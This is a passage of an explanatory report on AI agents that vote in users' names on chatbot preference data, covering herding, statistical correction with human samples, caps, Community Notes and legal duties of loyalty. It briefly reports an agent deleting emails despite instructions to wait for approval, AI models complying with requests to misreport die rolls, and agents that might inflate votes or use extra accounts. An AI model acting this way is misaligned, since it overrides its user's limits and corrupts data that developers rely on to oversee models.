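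Some of the disagreement could be random, because the study did not compare copies trained on the same feedback, but chance is unlikely to explain its consistent direction. The researchers deliberately chose a lopsided audience and strong training to make any effect visible. With lighter training, copies of two of the models disagreed on less than 4% of the questions. The study therefore shows that feedback can make models diverge, but it did not measure how far this has happened in commercial products.

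Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models that learned from their own audiences. Small initial differences could grow as each model attracted more like-minded users and learned from them. Pulling the models back towards a shared baseline slowed this growth, much as returning to the original model does in the loop above. The simulation assumes that users notice and respond to the differences, which the experiments didn't test.

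Pooling the feedback largely stopped the two copies of the model from diverging. In a small test with one model, their disagreement was 31.9% when each learned from its own audience and 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

Voting agents could make votes more alike within each group while moving the groups further apart. If Democrats' agents ran on one model and Republicans' agents on another, each group's votes would drift towards its model's default. Pooling the votes would help if those defaults differed. In the worked example, if half of the agents on each side defaulted to A and half to B, the combined vote would be 46 to 54, and B would win as it should. Pooling would make no difference if all of the agents defaulted to A.

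### Training on AI feedback openly

Developers already train models on AI judgements deliberately and openly, as Anthropic did in its 2023 public exercise. LMArena (now Arena) wrote in 2024 that most language models learn from an AI judge or a reward model that approximates human preferences. If this is acceptable, it may seem odd to object to training on judgements from a user's agent.

The case for AI feedback is strong on some tasks. It is cheap and can cover far more comparisons than people can. Gârbacea notes that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of human judgements, mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. AI labels can also be more accurate than crowd workers' labels. However, *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) points out that most of the evidence for this comes from sorting data into categories,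 not from complex judgement. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict which answer a particular person would like.

With a declared AI judge, the developer knows which model made each judgement and can compare the model's judgements with people's, correct the model or replace it. In October 2026, for instance, Arena began using an AI judge to decide whether a failed command was an AI agent's own fault. Arena announced the change and explained how the scores would differ.

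If agents' votes enter the data as human votes, the developer no longer has a reliable human standard for such checks. In the worked example, a judge that always picks A agrees with 45% of the users' own votes but 56% of their agents' votes. A developer that mistook the agents' votes for human ones would think the judge was better than a coin flip when it was worse.

Counting the agents as people also makes the result look more certain than it is. A developer that asks one AI judge knows the answer is one model's opinion. But if 10,000 agents vote 56% to 44% for A, the usual margin of error is about one percentage point, so the result looks decisive even though only 45% of users prefer A.

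Voting by agents also shifts responsibility away from the developer. A developer that picks its own AI judge has to defend that choice, including to users who dislike the model's behaviour. When the same judgements are counted as the public's votes, the developer can tell those users that they lost the vote, even though most users shared their preference.

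## Human checks, limits on delegation and duties for voting agents

A developer that has mixed up users' own votes with their agents' votes can still ask a random sample of users to vote without their agents. The developer can use their answers to measure how far off the agents are and correct the total.

### A random sample of users who vote themselves

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Here the measurements are votes that people cast themselves, and the predictions are agents' votes. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, then

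corrected share for A = agents' average + average of (user's own vote − agent's vote) in the sample

In a larger version of the shared-default example, 10,000 agents vote and 56% choose A. The developer asks another 400 randomly chosen users to vote themselves, and compares each user's vote with their agent's. In 44 cases the agent chose A and the user chose B, and the reverse never happened. The agents' votes therefore overstate support for A by 11 percentage points, and the corrected figure is 45%.

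The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_a² / N)

where s_d² is the variance of the differences between users and their agents, s_a² is the variance of the agents' votes, n is 400 and N is 10,000. This comes to about 3.2 points, so the developer can be fairly confident that most users prefer B. The 400 human votes alone would have a margin of 4.9 points. To reach 3.2 points without the agents, the developer would have to ask about 920 people.

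Inaccurate agents can make the estimate worse. Suppose users are evenly split and the agents match only 62% of their votes, as in the Stanford class, with errors on both sides. The margin is then 6.1 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the agents. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight, λ:

corrected share = users' average in the sample + λ × (all agents' average − average of the sampled users' agents)

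Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 counts only the human votes. The method picks λ from the data. For the 62% agents, the best λ gives a margin of about 4.8 points, hardly better than having no agents.

Real agents may offer little more than that. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested models of particular people on 12 behavioural experiments. Each model was built from more than 500 of that person's answers. Even under ideal conditions, the models could have reduced the variance of the estimate by at most 6.7% in the best experiment and by less than 1% in ten others. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the models reproduced the average effect well but gave almost no information about which people differed from the average.

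The models in those experiments knew little about each person that was relevant to the questions, and an agent that had interviewed its user about chatbots might do better. But the gains were also below 7% in a second test, on political attitudes, where the models knew each person's party. Human answers were much better at removing average errors. GPT-5.4's average deviation from the human results fell from 26.5 to 3.7 with 500 human answers. The main reason to ask a random sample of users is therefore to catch a shared bias, and developers shouldn't expect to be able to ask far fewer people.

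#### What can spoil the sample

The correction requires that the sampled users and everyone else be random draws from the same population, and that the agents have not learned from the sampled votes. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out the same conditions for simulated survey answers. When Wang and colleagues applied one group's correction to another group, Llama 4 Scout's deviation stayed near 29 no matter how many human answers they added.

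Above all, the sampled votes must be the users' own. If half of the 400 users ask their agents and copy their answers, the measured gap falls from 11 points to 5.5 and the corrected figure becomes 50.5%, so A wins again. The margin of error also shrinks, to 2.4 points, because the copied votes make the agents look more accurate than they are.

Missing replies can distort the corrected figure similarly. People who care little about a question may both tell their agents little and ignore the developer's request. If users whose agents misrepresented them are half as likely to reply as the others, the corrected figure is about 50.2%.

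How many people would consult an AI depends heavily on where the developer recruits them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that an AI had helped write the answers. They found such signs for under 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI seemed to do so, but the rate there was already so low that this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced apparent AI use but also led to worse answers.

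These signs are of little use when users answer by clicking. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) examines whether agents that complete web surveys unaided pass attention checks by reasoning or by picking up clues from how the page is built. Removing the clues would help only if agents rely on them. A developer could instead afford a phone call or supervised session with each of a few hundred sampled users.

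Correcting a reward model is harder than correcting a single percentage. Suppose agents favour the longer answer, which is A in half of the comparisons and B in the other half. Their errors cancel out in A's overall share, but the reward model still learns that longer is better. The developer would have to measure the gap between users' and agents' votes separately for long and short answers, and for any other feature that might matter. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about AI judges, whose errors may balance out over typical comparisons but not over the ones a developer selects because they seem most informative. Training on those can pull the reward scores away from what people want. *DIAL* (2026) first removes the judges' bias towards an answer's position on the screen, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to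 decide how far to trust the judges on everything else.

### Rules for counting agents' votes

To compare agents with their users, a developer has to know which votes came from agents. If agents labelled their votes, the developer could also keep a human-only data set and remove the agents' votes if something went wrong. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that at present an agent usually presents its user's credentials and so looks like the user. The brief recommends credentials that would let a website check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised it to do.

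In Xu and Malkin's survey tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often said they were AI and refused surveys that weren't meant for them. But a user who wants to hide an agent can choose one that is less likely to disclose that it is AI, and will have a reason to do so if labelled votes count for less.

#### Caps and discounts

A cap limits the share of the total that can come from agents on any one model, which reduces what an outsider could gain by influencing that model. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users have agents on the same model, and the other 300 use different models or vote themselves. To hold the large group to a share c of the total, each of its votes gets the weight

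w = 300c / (700 × (1 − c))

With a cap of 25%, w is one seventh, so 700 people count as 100. Some of them may have chosen the model because it works best in their language. The cap also has no effect if the other models share the same default. A company could evade it by selling one model under several names.

Some models are more persuasive than others, so giving everyone the same model would treat users equally in one respect. In 5,947 simulated discussions about budgets, Anthis and colleagues found that the group's decision came closer to a person's wishes when Claude Opus 5 represented them than when any of four other models did. Mistral Large did worst. But if everyone had Opus, all the agents would share one default, so a developer has to weigh equal representation against the risk of herding.

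Another option is to discount correlated votes, whatever model they come from, using the earlier formula. But it is hard to tell shared errors from shared opinions. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposes funding projects according to how many people contribute, faces a similar problem. It describes collusion as perhaps its greatest challenge, because discouraging people from acting together conflicts with building a community.

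A thousand people who all want brisk answers should have a thousand votes. Discounting their agents' matching votes is justified only if the agents make the same mistakes about their users, and a developer can find that out only by asking the users. Once the developer has asked a random sample, it can use their answers to correct the result directly and has little need for a discount.

#### Leaving the ballot blank

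If agents abstain when they know too little about their users, the model's default stays out of the count. Had the agents in the shared-default example done this, A would have received 36 votes and B 44. A's share would have been 45%, the same as its support among the users.

Having agents abstain when they would be guessing works only if they can tell when they are guessing, and guess equally often for users on each side. Suppose 45% of users prefer A and 55% prefer B. If agents knew enough to vote for 90% of the users who prefer A but only 60% of those who prefer B, A would win with about 55% of the votes. Such differences are likely, since models predicted some groups of Brazilians less accurately than others. A developer could reduce the problem by asking a sample of the users whose agents abstained which option they prefer.

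All these rules can hurt people who need an agent to take part, such as those who can't see the screen or read the language of the ballot. A blind user who tells an agent to pick the brisk answer has made the choice, even though the agent clicks the button. A label should therefore record who made the choice, so that the developer can count a dictated vote as a human one. People who only lack time are harder to accommodate, because their agents make the choice for them.

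### Community Notes, where AI writes and people rate

The social network X already runs a large system in which AI does much of the writing but only people vote. Its Community Notes programme adds corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate them, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI systems that write notes, but only people's ratings decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

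The programme uses several of the rules above. Raters see a label on AI-written notes. A new AI writer has to pass quality checks on 50 notes before any of its notes reach raters, and its daily limit then depends on its

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This rewards writers for holding back weak notes, which lower their hit rate. X's own system, the Community Writer, submitted notes for only 12% to 30% of the posts it had drafted notes for, depending on how many users had asked for one. An alignment process could set similar limits for voting agents, based on how often each agent matched its user in a random check.

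AI writers took over much of the work within a year. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts that wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters found the AI notes helpful more than twice as often as human-written ones. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that appeared publicly, according to the news outlet Indicator. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the public notes. Still, for 30% of the posts with a helpful note, only people had proposed notes.

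The number of accounts was a poor guide to how many organisations were behind the notes. Indicator described the programme as increasingly in the hands of a few hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026), who studies election rumours and built her own AI note writer, had found that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

Whoever writes the notes also influences the result, even though people do the rating. X trains the Community Writer on notes that raters liked before. X also filters out drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and deletes some notes after as few as three ratings, so raters choose only from what is left. Requiring agreement between opposing groups can also block corrections. DiResta describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in a Los Angeles mayoral election. People and AI systems both submitted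 corrections, but none got enough agreement to appear.

The Engadget article *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a test in which contributors can ask AI to draft a note, which others then rate or help improve.

Developers could divide the work on a chatbot's rules in the same way. Agents would propose rules in their users' names, and the users would vote on them. The developer could then still check its AI judges against human votes. But this would do little for people who have no time to vote, the group that voting agents were meant to help. Human attention is scarce even on X, where 54% of the notes still undecided in June had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to appear.

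### Approval, expiry and correction

A random sample can correct the vote total, but not the individual votes of users outside the sample. To correct those votes, users need some control over their own agents.

The strictest human check is to have the user approve each vote before it is cast. DiResta approves her bot's notes before they go to raters because the system is new and sometimes unreliable. That is practical for someone who built the bot and wants to watch it, but few people would read 275 votes before confirming them. A better use of their time would be to answer a few randomly chosen questions before seeing the agent's answers. The users' answers would also give the developer its human sample.

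Telling an agent to wait for approval may not be enough. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. The website that collects the votes should therefore ask the user for confirmation directly, rather than rely on the agent to ask.

In the human trial by Anthis and colleagues, most people preferred joining the discussion to being represented by an agent, but they preferred an agent to the simplest alternative, in which a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that alternative and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part themselves. They may therefore value an invitation to vote directly on an important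 question more than another request for approval.

#### Permission that runs out

An expiring mandate lets an agent vote only until a set date or on a named ballot, after which the user has to renew it. Event Horizon's agents on Arbitrum had no such limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, each limited to one task, that users can revoke at any time.

Renewal is also a chance to update what the agent knows. Fulay and colleagues suggest that funds ask investors for their views at the start and periodically afterwards, particularly before votes on subjects the funds can anticipate. They worry that investors who delegate everything will gradually lose the ability to judge such questions.

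There is little evidence on how many people would renew. Few HABERMOLT users revised their agents' opinions, so many mandates might lapse. That would be fair if the users had lost interest, but it would also remove busy people who were content with their agents. If renewal took a single tap, it would be little better than silence as evidence that users still approved of their agents. Asking users two or three questions at each renewal would be a reasonable compromise.

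#### Corrections that reach past votes

When a user corrects an agent, the correction should also apply to votes the agent has already cast. The agent could therefore record which facts about its user each vote relied on. If the user later deleted the note "dislikes caveats", the agent could find every vote that relied on it, work out which would change, and show those to the user.

If votes need correcting, the developer can simply replace them before training. Afterwards it would have to retrain the reward model or wait until the next round, so a delay between collecting votes and using them would make corrections much easier. A similar delay let Compound's members cancel a transfer from their treasury. But correcting votes requires the developer or the agent's maker to keep a record linking each vote to a person, which is a privacy risk and makes it easier to sell votes. The record could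 stay on the user's own device, but then nobody else could use it to investigate a problem.

### Who answers for a dishonest vote

Control also brings responsibility, and delegation can blur it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The table shows how many were honest:

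| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Through a machine trained on examples they chose | about 50% |
| Through a machine they gave a goal, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, gave almost the same results. People who turned a dial towards profit could gain from false reports without having to spell out a lie. Even so, when delegation was voluntary, about half of the participants delegated, whichever kind of machine they had.

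In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. They asked the AI to cheat about as often as they asked humans, but human agents frequently refused to cheat outright, even though complying would have earned them more. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness. These models are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

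People who vote on preferences are seldom paid more for one answer than for another, so they have less reason to cheat. They may still want more influence. In the simulations by Anthis and colleagues, people gained influence when their agents exaggerated the budget they wanted, but gained more when the agents stated the true figures. An agent told to "make my views count" might exaggerate ratings or vote from several accounts, even though its user asked for neither. The user could blame the agent, and its maker could reply that it had pursued the user's goal.

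Specific instructions would make it clearer who was at fault. The die-roll results suggest that such instructions would also make people more honest, and that developers should ban particular practices, such as voting from a second account, instead of asking agents to be fair. Users could then be responsible for their instructions, makers for how their agents carried them out, and developers for checking the votes before training on them. All three would need access to the agent's instructions and log to show who had failed.

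### Loyalty and the law

An agent's maker may also have interests of its own. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build or run agents for consumers, particularly in health care and finance. The companies would bear the duty because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

The duty would require companies to disclose business relationships that could influence the agent. It would bar them from steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harmed the users' interests. Companies could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use, such as training a model. They would also need consent before some high-stakes actions.

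The rule on data matters most for voting agents. A company that supplied an agent would need the user's permission for the vote and also for training its own models on what the agent had learned about the user. The rule against steering is harder to apply. An agent may favour its maker's answers only because their style is familiar to it, and a regulator would have to decide whether the company was responsible for a bias it had not intended.

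Even a loyal agent can know too little about its user and vote for the default. Managers who vote clients' shares owe a duty of care as well as loyalty, and a similar duty for voting agents could require makers to test their agents' fidelity to users and publish the results. Enforcement also can't depend on users suing, because most would never notice a breach and few would lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

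#### Agents that no platform controls

Other proposals would remove the conflict of interest by giving users control of the agent. Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the models, code and data behind agents that represent them politically, and mentions Apertus and Mimir, two "sovereign AI" projects, as steps in this direction. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Kapoor and colleagues for "agent advocates", which would work for one person much as a lawyer does.

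Requiring voting agents to be independent of the developer whose models are being voted on would prevent that developer from using its own agents to influence the vote. It wouldn't prevent herding, since a million independently run agents could all use the same free model. Users might also have to accept a weaker model, which could misjudge their views more often.

#### What the law requires now

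As of August 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI agents, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The closest thing to one was Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June. It would have makers of agents register with the FTC and would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop expiring credentials that users can revoke, but wouldn't require registered companies to use them.

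State laws mostly cover narrower subjects, such as deepfakes or automated decisions in areas like employment and housing. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that focuses on transparency. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended use. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider this a poor fit for agents that work across many services.

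The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its AI cases in 2024 were about companies that exaggerated what their products could do, so a company that advertised 95% fidelity without evidence could plausibly face a similar case. It is less clear whether the FTC could act against a company that promised nothing and whose agents quietly voted for the default. The FTC's endorsement guidelines require disclosure of business ties that could affect a recommendation's credibility, but nobody knows yet whether it will apply them to agents that act on their own.
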